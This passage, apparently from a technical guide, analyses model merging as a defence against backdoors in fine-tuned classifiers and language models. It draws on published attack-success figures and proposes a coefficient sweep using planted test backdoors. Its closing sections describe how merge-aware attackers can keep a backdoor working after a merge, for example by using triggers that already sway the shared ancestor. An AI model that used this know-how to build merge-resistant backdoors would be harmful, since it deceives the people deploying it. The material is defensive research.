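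Models with a common ancestor can still merge badly. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) describes tests of every pair among 70 image models, all fine-tuned from the same checkpoint for the same task with different training settings. Success often depended on how closely the task vectors agreed in direction. This is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Pawlak and colleagues report averages of 0.54 to 0.56 for image models fine-tuned on the same data. In the two-weight example, the task vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.2) have a similarity of 0.18. Without the backdoor it would be 0.89. In a real model, however, the backdoor may be too small a part of the task vector to change the similarity much, so a normal value is no evidence that the model is clean.

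### A clean ancestor

The favourable case for the insurer is a clean ancestor, with any backdoor entering during the suspect model's fine-tuning. Write θ₀ for the ancestor, τ_S and τ_P for the honest task vectors of the suspect and proved models, and b for the backdoor vector:

θ_suspect = θ₀ + τ_S + b

θ_proved = θ₀ + τ_P

The merged model is then

θ(a) = θ₀ + aτ_S + (1 − a)τ_P + ab

The ancestor's weights keep their full strength because the two coefficients add up to one. The backdoor vector appears only in the suspect model, so the merge multiplies it by a.

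This result relies on θ₀ being clean and on the proved model's own fine-tuning adding no backdoor of the same kind.

### A backdoored ancestor

Now suppose the backdoor was already in the checkpoint that both developers downloaded. The ancestor is θ₀ + b, and both models inherit all of it:

θ_suspect = θ₀ + b + τ_S

θ_proved = θ₀ + b + τ_P

θ(a) = θ₀ + b + aτ_S + (1 − a)τ_P

The coefficient no longer multiplies b, so the merged model contains the whole backdoor vector whatever value the insurer chooses. Task arithmetic has the same problem because it does not scale the ancestor's weights.

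The suspect model can have the same weights in both cases, as in the table, where the insurer has downloaded (1.6, 1.3) in both columns. On the left, the suspect model's fine-tuning added a backdoor of 0.8 to the second weight. On the right, the public checkpoint already contained the backdoor, and the fine-tuning was honest.

| | Clean ancestor | Backdoored ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Common ancestor | (1.0, 0.5) | (1.0, 1.3) |
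| Suspect model | (1.6, 1.3) | (1.6, 1.3) |
| Proved model | (1.4, 0.3) | (1.4, 1.1) |
| Merged model, a = 0.5 | (1.5, 0.8) | (1.5, 1.2) |
| Merged model, a = 0.25 | (1.45, 0.55) | (1.45, 1.15) |
| Backdoor vector in the merge, a = 0.25 | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0.8) |

The proved model's training proof would be valid in both columns.

The relevant common ancestor is the latest checkpoint that the two models share, which may not be the original pre-trained one. If both developers started from the same instruction-tuned version of a public model, the common ancestor includes that instruction tuning and any backdoor it introduced.

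### A proved safety stage on an unproved base

One way to get a proved model is to fine-tune a base model of unknown history on examples of safe behaviour and prove only the fine-tuning. This takes far less computation than proving pre-training, and the proof is genuine. But if the base has a backdoor, an insurer that merges the fine-tuned model with the base, or with another descendant of the base, is in the backdoored-ancestor case.

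Merging with the base itself is the clearest example. The base has no task vector of its own, so the formula reduces to

θ(a) = θ₀ + b + (1 − a)τ_P

Averaging the base and the safety-tuned model gives the base plus half of the change made by safety fine-tuning. With the numbers in the right-hand column, the base is (1.0, 1.3), the safety-tuned model is (1.4, 1.1), and their average is (1.2, 1.2). The merge adds no clean copy of the base, because the insurer never had one.

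Ordinary tests would not reveal a problem. The two models are closely related, so performance is likely to change smoothly as the weights are interpolated from one to the other. The merged model may even be more accurate than both, as happened with the instruction-tuned models in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*.

The safety fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor by itself, since later training can overwrite earlier training. Let r_P be the fraction of the backdoor vector that survives in the proved model, and r_S the fraction that survives in the suspect model. The fraction in the merge is

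ar_S + (1 − a)r_P

This is a weighted average, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of the two fractions. In the right-hand column, the proved model's fine-tuning happened to lower the second weight by 0.2, which leaves 0.6 of the original 0.8, or 75%. The suspect model still has 100%, so an equal merge has 87.5%, and merging restores some of the backdoor. If only the safety stage weakens the backdoor, the insurer would do better to deploy the safety-tuned model alone. The attack success rate does not follow these fractions exactly, but the algebra shows no advantage to merging.

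Without a proof of pre-training, the insurer has to trust the common ancestor. That may be reasonable if a well-known laboratory published the checkpoint and an anonymous account published the suspect model, but it is much less so if the insurer doubts the checkpoint itself.

### No common ancestor

A partner from a separate pre-training run could dilute a backdoor in the suspect model's base, because it would not have inherited that base. But the units of the two models are in unrelated orders. Song and Zheng describe the usual effect of averaging such networks as catastrophic, even when both are equally accurate. The insurer would have to align them first, by finding a rearrangement π of the proved model that leaves its behaviour unchanged and puts its units in matching positions:

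θ(a) = aθ_suspect + (1 − a)π(θ_proved)

In the input-doubling example, π is a single swap. After it, the two networks are identical and so is their average.

Ainsworth and colleagues made this practical for image networks. Their fastest method looks for the reordering that minimises the distance between the two sets of weights. Finding the best one is computationally intractable for networks with more than two layers, so the method reorders one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until nothing changes. It needs no data and finishes in seconds or minutes. They used it to connect two separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with no barrier, but only after making the networks much wider than usual. On ImageNet, reordering reduced the barrier by 67%.

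A newer method works at normal width in some cases. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) merged pairs of VGG-11 image networks that were each about 86.7% accurate on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging produced a network that was 60.9% accurate, and aligning the pair first, using only the weights, raised this to 87.1%. On the harder CIFAR-100 task, the paper merged very wide ResNet-20 networks that were 74.5% accurate. The merged network was 70.2% accurate when alignment used only the weights and 73.2% when it also used sample images.

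Their method doesn't try to pair up similar units. It looks for an ordering in which each model's weights ignore the other model's signals. Write W_S and W_P for the two models' weights in some layer, and h_S and h_P for the signals that reach that layer. The method tries to make W_S h_P and W_P h_S zero, so that the merged layer computes

½(W_S + W_P) × ½(h_S + h_P) = ¼(W_S h_S + W_P h_P)

Both models' calculations continue side by side, and the merged model behaves like an ensemble, which runs two models and adds up their scores. This is a problem for the insurer because the suspect model's calculation remains intact, presumably including its backdoor. On a letter containing the trigger, the result would depend on whether the suspect model's score for "pay" outweighed the proved model's score for "investigate".

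Lowering the coefficient doesn't help much either. Under the conditions Ito and colleagues set out, the models' shares of the final score are in the ratio a^L to (1 − a)^L for a network with L layers. With 11 layers and a = 0.25, that is 1 to 177,147, so the suspect model's skill would disappear along with its backdoor. Nobody has tested the method on backdoored models. An insurer content with an ensemble could instead run both models, which takes twice the computation but avoids the alignment problem.

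### Separately trained transformers

Reordering units is not enough to align language models, which are transformers. A transformer's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words matter for the current one, use some pairs of weight matrices only as a product. For example, two heads with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have a product of 1, but averaging their weights gives (0, 0), which has a product of 0. Many other changes to the two matrices also leave their product the same, and an alignment method has to search through all of them.

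*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) included several of these changes in its search. Its best method first matches weights, then trains the alignment to minimise the merged model's error on sample data. For small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, this reduced the barrier in loss, the quantity that training minimises, from 1.69 to zero. The method also found zero-barrier paths between models of different widths, as long as the larger model had most of the weight in the merge.

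The results for language models are worse. Theus and colleagues trained two six-layer GPT-2-style models on a collection of books. The reported dimensions imply about 45 million parameters per model. Plain averaging had a barrier of 4.35, matching weights reduced it to 1.57, and the trained alignment to 0.41. If the loss is measured in nats, as is usual, a barrier of 4.35 multiplies perplexity by about 77 and one of 0.41 by about 1.5, which is a large improvement but still a serious loss of quality.

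Larger training sets make alignment harder. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, replaced parts of trained transformers with random weights, retrained those parts in separate runs, and tried to align the results. When they replaced only the first attention layer, the models were reliably connected after alignment. When they replaced the whole model, they found connections only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large text collections, 12-layer models did not connect, even after many attempts with different seeds and orderings of the heads. Tran and colleagues note that a good alignment may still exist, because no general method can certify that a search has found the best one.

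Two other groups have combined much larger language models by changing only part of one of them. *Transport and Merge* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) transferred weights from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters into 1-billion-parameter Llama models. The method ran both models on a small set of texts, identified units that behaved alike, and adjusted the target model's most active units. In the main Malay test, this raised average accuracy across five subject areas from 41.7% to 44.5%, and further training raised it to 46.5%. The method worked best when the larger model's coefficient was about 0.05 to 0.15, and higher values worsened performance in several subject areas.

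The direction of the transfer would matter to the insurer. If the suspect model were the target, most of its weights would stay the same. These would probably include the weights of units that respond only to the trigger, because those units would not count as active on ordinary letters. If the proved model were the target, it would receive a small contribution from the suspect model. That should be safer, but accuracy might improve by only a few points. Cui and colleagues did not measure how a transfer in either direction affects a backdoor.

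In *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say that directly averaging models from different families, such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, is ill-posed because their layers differ in number, size and internal structure. They instead train a separate network that uses a Qwen adapter to predict corrections to a Llama adapter. On fact-extraction tasks, the resulting model had an average F1 score (which combines precision and completeness) of 71.4, compared with 78.4 for Llama models fine-tuned for each task and 84.4 for the Qwen models that supplied the knowledge.

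None of these experiments fully averaged two separately pre-trained language models of a size the insurer would want to deploy. For now, the insurer should require the two models to share a common ancestor and accept that merging cannot remove a backdoor inherited from that ancestor.

### A short check before merging

The insurer can start by checking the models' configuration files for the same number of layers, layer widths, number of attention heads and method for encoding word positions. The tokenizers, which split text into numbered fragments, should match too. If fragment 5,000 is "claim" in one model and "river" in the other, averaging row 5,000 of their vocabulary tables mixes two unrelated words. Fine-tuners sometimes add their own fragments, and the insurer should handle the rows for those separately.

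Next, the insurer should establish whether both models descend from the same public checkpoint. For the proved model, the proof should contain a hash of the starting checkpoint. For the suspect model, the insurer usually has only the publisher's claim, but it can subtract the checkpoint's weights from the model's and measure the difference. Fine-tuning normally changes weights by a small fraction of their size, whereas a separately trained model would differ much more. A large difference doesn't rule out descent from the checkpoint, because somebody may have reordered the model's units after fine-tuning. Weight matching could detect and undo the reordering. The insurer should also look for later checkpoints that both models might share, and decide whether it trusts the publisher of the latest one.

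If either model comes as a LoRA adapter, the insurer should multiply the adapter's two thin matrices together and add the product to the base weights before merging. Averaging the thin matrices separately can fail for the same reason as with attention heads. For example, the pairs (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both have the product 6, but they average to (0, 0), whose product is 0.

Finally, the insurer should measure accuracy on held-out claim letters along the line between the models, for example in steps of 0.1 from a = 0 to a = 1. The comparison should allow for the proved model being worse. If the suspect model is 94% accurate and the proved model 86%, an accuracy of about 88% at a = 0.25 means there is no barrier at that point. An accuracy of 60% would mean the models do not line up and the insurer needs a different partner model. The letters in this test contain no triggers, so a backdoored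 ancestor would pass it easily.

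## Choosing the merge coefficient for ordinary backdoors

Once the insurer has two models that line up and an ancestor it trusts, it must choose *a*, the suspect model's coefficient in the merge. An ordinary backdoor is one whose maker did not expect anybody to merge the model. A small enough coefficient always defeats it, because at *a* = 0 the merged model is the proved model. How small *a* must be depends on how strongly the trigger pushes the suspect model towards the attacker's answer, which the insurer cannot measure without knowing the trigger.

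### Where the attacker's answer stops winning

A classifier scores each label and picks the highest. The gap between two scores is the margin. Suppose a suspicious letter contains the trigger. The suspect model scores "pay" 6 points above "investigate", while the proved model, which has never seen the trigger, scores "investigate" 4 points above "pay". If merging the weights mixed the scores in the same proportions, the merged model's margin in favour of "pay" would be

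6a − 4(1 − a) = 10a − 4

The margin changes sign at a = 0.4. An equal average removes most of the suspect model's original margin but leaves a margin of 1, so the attacker still wins. At a = 0.3 the margin is −1 and the letter goes to an investigator.

If the suspect model instead favours "pay" by 60 points, the merged margin is 64a − 4 and the threshold falls to about 0.06. In general, if the suspect model scores the attacker's answer s points above the alternative and the proved model scores it p points below, the attack fails when a is less than p/(s + p). An attacker can increase s just by training for longer, because ordinary training keeps pushing the scores apart after the model gets every poisoned example right.

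Each letter has its own s and p, and therefore its own threshold. As a falls, the ASR drops each time a letter crosses its threshold, and it drops abruptly if the thresholds are close together. That would explain the sharp change in ASR that Pawlak and colleagues measured in their image model.

Deep networks follow this arithmetic only roughly, because a merge mixes weights and the layers then multiply them together. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, work through the case of two layers with no activation function. If fine-tuning changes the layers W₁ and W₂ by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, the network's overall calculation changes by

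W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁

Scaling both changes by *a* multiplies the first two terms by *a* and the last by *a*². The last term was much smaller than the others in the simulations, so the total effect is nearly proportional to *a*, as in the toy example. In a network with dozens of layers and with activation functions that switch units on and off, the true threshold could be some way above or below the calculated one.

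### The first measurements

Arora and colleagues published the first results in early 2024, mostly on BERT, already an old model. They fine-tuned one clean model and five backdoored ones on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. Each backdoor had a different kind of trigger: rare words such as "cf" and "tq", the sentence "I watched this movie", an unusual sentence structure, substituted synonyms, or words already associated with the target label. They then averaged different groups of these models, weighting each model equally. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

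| Trigger (attack) | Backdoored model alone | With one clean model, a = 1/2 | Five backdoored models, a = 1/5 | All six models, a = 1/6 | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words (BadNet) | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Fixed sentence (InsertSent) | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure (Syntactic) | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonyms (LWS) | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
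| Label-related words (BITE) | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

The often-quoted cut of about 75% in attack success rate (ASR) comes from merging all six models. The insurer has only two, and merging two lowered the average ASR only from 95.0% to 51.3%. With rare words as the trigger, the attack still worked more than half the time.

The six-model merge came close to the clean model's ASR on most tasks. Its average ASR was 2.8% on news sorting, against 2.1% for a clean model, and 50.5% on offensive language, against 42.4%. The biggest gap was on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The average ASR there was 26.5%, against 15.4% for a clean model, and the fixed-sentence attack still succeeded 28.9% of the time, against 11.7%.

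The share of poisoned training data made little difference. With synonym triggers on SST-2, the six-model merge had an ASR of 26.8% when the attacker had poisoned 1% of the data and 32.0% when the attacker had poisoned 20%. Newer and larger models did at least as well as BERT. With rare-word triggers, the merged RoBERTa-large, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B models had ASRs of 8.1%, 7.0% and 5.0%.

### Two failures

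In the SST-2 experiments, the clean partner had trained on the same reviews as the backdoored model, without the poison. The insurer's proved model will probably have trained on different letters. Arora and colleagues tested partners with different training data by merging each backdoored SST-2 model with clean models trained on IMDB, Yelp or Amazon reviews. With the IMDB model as the only partner, the rare-word backdoor still had an ASR of 99.5% and the fixed-sentence backdoor 99.4%, so the merge had almost no effect. The Yelp model reduced the rare-word backdoor's ASR to 84.8%, and the Amazon model reduced it to 78.0%.

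IMDB reviews and SST-2 sentences are both about films, so a shared subject was evidently not enough. The amount of training might explain the result. IMDB is by far the smallest of the three datasets in their standard versions, and a partner model that has learned less may counteract the attacker's answer less strongly.

Adding more of these partners helped a lot. Averaging the results over the possible choices of partner gives something close to a coefficient sweep:

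| Suspect's coefficient | Clean partners | ASR, rare words | ASR, fixed sentence | ASR, synonyms | Clean accuracy (rare-word model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.9% | 92.5% |
| 1/2 | 1 | 87.4% | 65.4% | 80.3% | 91.5% |
| 1/3 | 2 | 40.6% | 15.7% | 51.9% | 91.2% |
| 1/4 | 3 | 13.1% | 5.1% | 36.9% | 91.1% |

When the coefficient dropped from one half to one quarter, the rare-word attack success rate fell by 74 percentage points and clean accuracy fell by less than half a point. That is very encouraging for the insurer. But Arora and colleagues used only equally weighted averages, so a lower coefficient also meant more partners, and some of the improvement may come from having three different partners.

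They also merged backdoored models with pairs of sentiment models from the Hugging Face hub, using all 28 possible pairs of eight models whose training was undocumented. The ASR generally fell well below that of the backdoored model alone.

The second failure involved training time. Arora and colleagues trained clean and backdoored models for three, six or nine passes over the data and merged them in pairs. Merging a backdoored model trained for nine passes with a clean one trained for three gave an ASR of 67.3%, the worst of the nine combinations. The margin arithmetic predicts this, since longer training increases s for the backdoored model and shorter training reduces p for the clean one. The insurer will probably face the same situation, because proofs are expensive and the proved model will therefore tend to have less training.

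Differences in training length mattered much less when all six models were merged instead. Across a random sample of 200 of the 729 possible combinations, the ASR varied but stayed far below that of the unmerged backdoored models.

### Edited weights and language models that write text

Arora and colleagues also tried RIPPLEs, an attack that changes a pre-trained model's weights so that the backdoor survives later fine-tuning on clean data. They used it on BERT, then fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean SST-2 sentences. Merging this model with their other backdoored models neutralised the RIPPLEs backdoor. The other models descended from the ordinary BERT checkpoint, so the merged models did not share a backdoored ancestor.

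Three smaller tests used instruction-tuned language models, each merged with a single clean one:

- In the first, a trigger phrase made the model judge texts as positive. The ASR fell from 92% to 18%, against 15% for the clean model.
- The second used backdoored models from a public competition, which produced a harmful string when they saw the trigger. The ASR fell from 98.5% to 2.0%.
- The third model was supposed to mention McDonald's in its answers. It did so only 3.4% of the time before the merge, so the drop to 0.2% shows little.

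The first two results are far better than those from equally averaging two BERT models. This may be because a model must choose the attacker's word many times in a row to write a particular string, while a classifier has to go wrong only once. If each of ten words has an 80% chance of surviving the merge, independently of the others, the whole string appears only about 11% of the time.

*BadJudge* (2025) extends these tests to somewhat newer models, which score other models' answers from 1 to 5. The attack made a Mistral-7B judge give top marks to answers containing the rare word "cf", with an ASR of 93.8%. Merging this judge equally with a second poisoned judge reduced the ASR to 0.0% and the average score from 4.9 to 1.62. The researchers chose a coefficient of 0.5 because both models were poisoned, so there was no reason to give either one a smaller coefficient. The insurer suspects only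 one of its models, so it can give that model a coefficient below 0.5.

Merging had an inconsistent effect on ordinary performance in *BadJudge*. Agreement with a reference judge, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 45.0% to 53.8% after merging for the strongest attack, but fell from 55.0% to 35.0% for the weakest. The tests used only 80 prompts, so even a result of no successful attacks is compatible with a true ASR of nearly 4%.

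*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors made by editing weights, including BadEdit. Its defence fine-tunes a small clean adapter on less than a tenth of the training data and merges the resulting model with the backdoored one. On SST-2, the ASR of a BadEdit backdoor fell from 100% to 1.6% in Llama-2 7B and to 1.3% in DeepSeek-R1 7B. After the defence, the ASR of two other editing attacks, ROME and MEMIT, was 2.4% or less in both models. BadEdit had also reduced Llama-2's accuracy on clean reviews to 71.8%, and the defence raised it to 82.0%. However, the defence also adds dictionary explanations of key words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. These figures are for both measures together, so they overstate the effect of merging alone by an unknown amount.

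The small clean partner is attractive because proving its training would take little computation. If the insurer's developer trained it on 1,000 of its 10,000 labelled letters in batches of 64, one pass would take 16 steps. Proving those steps would take under five minutes at the rate reported for Verifiable Fine-Tuning, or about three days at VeriLoRA's rate for its smallest model. But Arora and colleagues' results on training length suggest that a briefly trained partner counteracts the backdoor only weakly. Also, nobody has run Lethe's merge with a partner whose training was proved.

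### Why some later figures are so much lower

In two studies of merge-aware backdoors, the ordinary attacks almost vanished after merging. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) used them as baselines for its own attack. It merged six copies of CLIP, a model that matches images with text labels, each fine-tuned for a different task, such as recognising everyday objects, cars or traffic signs. One copy contained a BadNets backdoor, whose trigger is a patch covering 1% of the image. Task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3 cut the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 4.99%. Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored CLIP model with nine clean ones for the same task, at a coefficient of 0.1, and measured an ASR of 0.2%.

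The table compares these with the text results for rare words, which are the text version of BadNets.

| Test | Labels | Models merged | Suspect's coefficient | ASR after merging | ASR without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, BERT | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 59.3% | 8.6% |
| Li and colleagues, RoBERTa-large | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 39.3% | 4.1% |
| Arora and colleagues, BERT | 2 | 6 | 0.17 | 12.7% | 8.6% |
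| Zhang and colleagues, CLIP | 100 | 6 | 0.3 | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| Pawlak and colleagues, CLIP | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2% | – |

The coefficient explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues examined CLIP's internal representations of triggered images. At a coefficient of 1, these representations form a tight cluster that the model labels as the attacker's class. As the coefficient falls, they spread apart, each moving towards where the image's real content would place it.

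The ASR also depends on the number of labels, because ordinary mistakes raise it on a two-label task but hardly at all on a task with 100 labels. The insurer has a two-label task, so it should not expect an ASR of 0.2%, however well the merge works.

The partner models' training also differed. Pawlak and colleagues' nine clean models had trained on the same images as the backdoored one, so they pushed the merged model towards the correct label. Zhang and colleagues' five had trained on other tasks, and the task vectors were almost at right angles to each other (average cosine similarity 0.042), so these models had little effect on the backdoored task in either direction. Most of the resistance must have come from the pre-trained CLIP weights, which task arithmetic keeps at full strength.

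In the margin calculation, one clean model with a merge coefficient of 0.9 can replace nine with coefficients of 0.1 each, if they all counteract the backdoor equally. But nine models also average out one another's mistakes, which a single proved model cannot do.

Some ordinary attacks survive merging better than BadNets. Dynamic Backdoor, which optimises its trigger during training, kept an ASR of 20.88% in the same six-model CLIP merge, and 25.07% when the backdoored model's task used a different set of 100 image classes. A coefficient that suppresses a simple patch may not be low enough to suppress an optimised trigger.

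### Whether a clean partner is better

In Li and colleagues' RoBERTa-large tests, with the coefficient fixed at one half, a clean partner weakened the rare-word backdoor more than a backdoored partner did. The clean partner left the backdoor with an ASR of 39.3%, while partners with a different backdoor left it at 56.3%, 63.9% or 74.0%, depending on which backdoor they had. Merging five backdoored models worked better than merging one with a clean model, but it also lowered the coefficient from one half to one fifth, so that result doesn't show that the partner's cleanliness is unimportant.

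So when two models were merged, a clean partner worked considerably better. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for using a proved model, but the partner in the experiment was clean because the researchers had trained it themselves. A proof of training would give weaker assurance, since it cannot rule out poisoned data.

Merging may not remove a backdoor if the other model has one that overlaps with it. In an image test, Li and colleagues merged a vision model containing a backdoor called PhysicalBA with a clean one, and the ASR fell to 10.1%, the same as a clean model's. When the other model had a BadNets backdoor instead, both triggers kept an ASR of about 39.5%. The two rates were almost identical under every standard merge rule they tried, which suggests that each model also responded to the other's trigger, so the two backdoors probably functioned as one in the merge.

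### Averaging, TIES and Fisher merging

The merge rule made almost no difference when Arora and colleagues merged six models. The average ASR on SST-2 was 23.1% with plain averaging, 22.8% with TIES and 23.5% with Fisher merging. On the other three tasks, TIES ranged from 3.3 points better than averaging to 0.5 points worse, and Fisher merging was always slightly worse than averaging.

The choice of merging method mattered much more with two models. When Li and colleagues merged a clean model with a backdoored one, the ASR was 39.3% with averaging, 43.2% with DARE and 69.2% with TIES. Clean accuracy was about 96% in each case. TIES can keep a backdoor's change to a weight at full strength, as in the two-weight example. It also does this when the clean model's fine-tuning barely changed that weight, because trimming then removes the clean model's entry. With six models, another model is more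 likely to have an entry for the same weight. Arora and colleagues also found TIES worse than averaging when the partner models had been trained on other review collections.

In the six-task CLIP merge, TIES weakened the BadNets backdoor more than task arithmetic did, with an attack success rate of 1.98% against 4.99%. Zhang and colleagues note that the TIES-merged model stays closer to the pre-trained one. TIES also multiplied the merged weight changes by 0.3, so none was applied at full strength.

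Chen and colleagues' Lethe uses another rule, spherical interpolation or SLERP, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. If φ is the angle between them, the coefficients are

sin(aφ)/sin φ for the suspect model, and sin((1 − a)φ)/sin φ for the clean one

In the two-weight example, the angle is 27 degrees, and an equal SLERP merge gives each model a coefficient of 0.514, compared with 0.5 for averaging. The angle between fine-tuned descendants of one large checkpoint is usually much smaller, so for the insurer SLERP is practically the same as averaging.

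Li and colleagues' own method, module switching, builds the new model by taking each weight matrix whole from one model or the other, rather than averaging the two. The idea is that a backdoor runs through several matrices in sequence, so replacing some of them breaks the path. A search program looks for arrangements in which neighbouring matrices come from different models, and the defender then uses 20 to 50 clean examples per label to choose among the results. With a clean partner, this cut the rare-word ASR to 12.2%, compared with 39.3% for averaging, and clean accuracy stayed at 96.1%. It looks like the best option for two equally good models. Its drawback is that it draws on both models in similar amounts, so the insurer has no coefficient to turn down if the backdoor survives.

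For an unequal merge, plain averaging is the sensible default. It needs no training data, its effect on the backdoor vector is easy to calculate, and the more complicated rules did not reliably beat it.

### What the suspect model's skill costs

The insurer wants the suspect model because it gets some letters right that the proved model gets wrong, and the same arithmetic applies to those letters as to the backdoor. Suppose the suspect model is right about a letter by 6 points and the proved model is wrong by 4. The merged model is right only if a is above 0.4. The backdoor in the first example works above the same threshold, so no coefficient keeps the skill and removes the backdoor.

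Merging helps when the proved model is confident about triggered letters and only slightly wrong about the difficult ones. If it is wrong by 1 point instead of 4, the merged margin in favour of the right answer is

6a − (1 − a) = 7a − 1

which is positive above about 0.14. Any coefficient between 0.14 and 0.4 then corrects this letter and still blocks the backdoor. With the 60-point backdoor, whose threshold is 0.06, there is no such range.

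Arora and colleagues' competition models give an idea of how the two effects compare in practice. The backdoored model did worse than the clean one on four standard benchmarks, so the merge improved it, but the size of the change is what matters here. If performance changes linearly with the merge coefficient, an equal average should score halfway between the two models.

| | Backdoored model | Halfway | Merged model | Clean model |
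|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 54.9 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| PIQA | 67.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 72.5 |
| Lambada | 50.0 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 61.8 |
| ARC (easy) | 45.3 | 51.2 | 53.0 | 57.0 |
| ASR | 98.5 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The benchmark scores ended close to halfway between the two models' scores, while the ASR fell nearly to the clean model's value. The argument for choosing a coefficient depends entirely on this difference. However, it comes from a single pair of models, and the BERT results show that an equal average can also leave the ASR unchanged.

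Suppose the suspect model classifies 94% of the insurer's letters correctly and the proved model 86%. If accuracy rose linearly with the coefficient, the suspect model's weight in the merge, then a coefficient of 0.5 would keep four of the eight points of advantage, 0.25 would keep two, and 0.1 would keep less than one. A coefficient of 0.06 would keep about half a point. The insurer would be better off using the proved model alone than accepting a model of unknown origin into its claims system for so small a gain.

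### Sweeping the coefficient

The insurer can easily measure clean accuracy at every coefficient, but it cannot measure the ASR of any hidden backdoor because it does not know the trigger. It can instead plant its own backdoors and use their ASR as a proxy. None of the merging studies used this method to choose a coefficient, but it requires only the two models, some labelled letters and a modest amount of fine-tuning.

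1. **Set the limits first.** The insurer decides on the lowest clean accuracy it will accept and the largest rise in ASR above the proved model's own. It also sets aside some letters for a final check, because the best result of a sweep is usually partly luck.

2. **Plant test backdoors.** It makes several copies of the suspect model and fine-tunes each on letters that include a known trigger. The triggers should include rare words and synonyms, which survived best in Arora and colleagues' merges of two models. Some copies should train for much longer than the suspect model probably did. Each test backdoor should have an ASR close to 100% before merging, or it is too weak to be informative.

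3. **Merge at each coefficient.** The insurer merges the original suspect model and every test copy with the proved model, for a from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. It measures clean accuracy on the original's merges and ASR on the copies'. The values at a = 0 belong to the proved model and give the floor for each trigger.

4. **Look for a range that meets both limits.** The lower end is the smallest coefficient with acceptable accuracy. The upper end is the largest at which every test backdoor, at that coefficient and all lower ones, stays near its floor.

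With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| a | Clean accuracy | ASR, fixed phrase | ASR, synonyms with long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.0% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 86.9% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 87.7% | 4% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 88.5% | 5% | 31% |
| 0.4 | 89.3% | 22% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 90.1% | 58% | 93% |

If the insurer needs 87.5% accuracy, 0.2 is the obvious choice. With 1,000 triggered letters, an ASR of 8% is barely distinguishable from 6%, so the insurer should repeat the test with more letters and smaller steps around 0.2. A coefficient of 0.3 would have looked safe if the insurer had tested only the fixed phrase. Among acceptable coefficients, lower ones are better because the real backdoor may be stronger than any of the stand-ins.

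The two coefficients do not have to add up to one. With task arithmetic, the insurer could keep the proved model's task vector at full strength and add only a fraction of the suspect's. If the common ancestor has no preference between the labels, the margin in the first example becomes 6a − 4, and the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.67. But two models trained for the same job have task vectors that partly overlap, so the sum can overshoot and damage accuracy. The insurer could check for this with a second sweep.

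The stand-ins are ordinary backdoors, so tests with them could miss a merge-aware attack. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, one such attack on Qwen-3.5-9B kept an attack success rate above 91% at every task-arithmetic coefficient tested, from 0.4 to 1.4.

If the insurer had insisted on 89% accuracy, no coefficient in the table would be acceptable. Lowering the requirement after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of setting it. The insurer could look for a better model whose training is proved, which would raise both the accuracy at low coefficients and the resistance to the trigger, or merge in more clean models descended from the same ancestor. It could also provisionally accept a higher coefficient and try to remove the rest of the backdoor by training the merged model on clean letters.

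## Allowing for attackers who expect a merge

An attacker can easily guess that somebody will merge a published model, because merging is both a known defence and a popular way to combine skills. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models*, count more than 160 merged descendants of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A backdoor designed to keep working after a merge is called a merge-aware attack.

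Research on these attacks usually assumes that the attacker publishes one model and fully controls its training. The attacker does not know which models the victim will add, which merge rule the victim will use, or what coefficient the published model will get. But the attacker knows the common ancestor, because the published model must descend from it to be mergeable.

In the margin calculation, an attack fails when the suspect model's coefficient *a* is below p/(s + p), where s is how strongly the suspect model favours the attacker's answer on a triggered input and p is how strongly the proved model opposes it. An attacker who expects a merge wants to lower this threshold by raising s or lowering p. Raising s only requires a stronger backdoor. An attacker who knows the ancestor can also lower p without touching the proved model.

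### A trigger that already works on the ancestor

Suppose the attacker finds a phrase that makes the common ancestor lean towards "pay" before anybody has planted a backdoor. The proved model descends from the same ancestor, so it may have some of the same leaning. It might now score "investigate" only half a point above "pay" on a triggered letter, instead of 4 points. If the suspect model still favours "pay" by 6 points, the merged margin is

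6a − 0.5(1 − a) = 6.5a − 0.5

and the threshold drops from 0.4 to about 0.08. If the phrase makes the proved model itself favour "pay" by a point, the margin is 5a + 1, which is positive at every coefficient.

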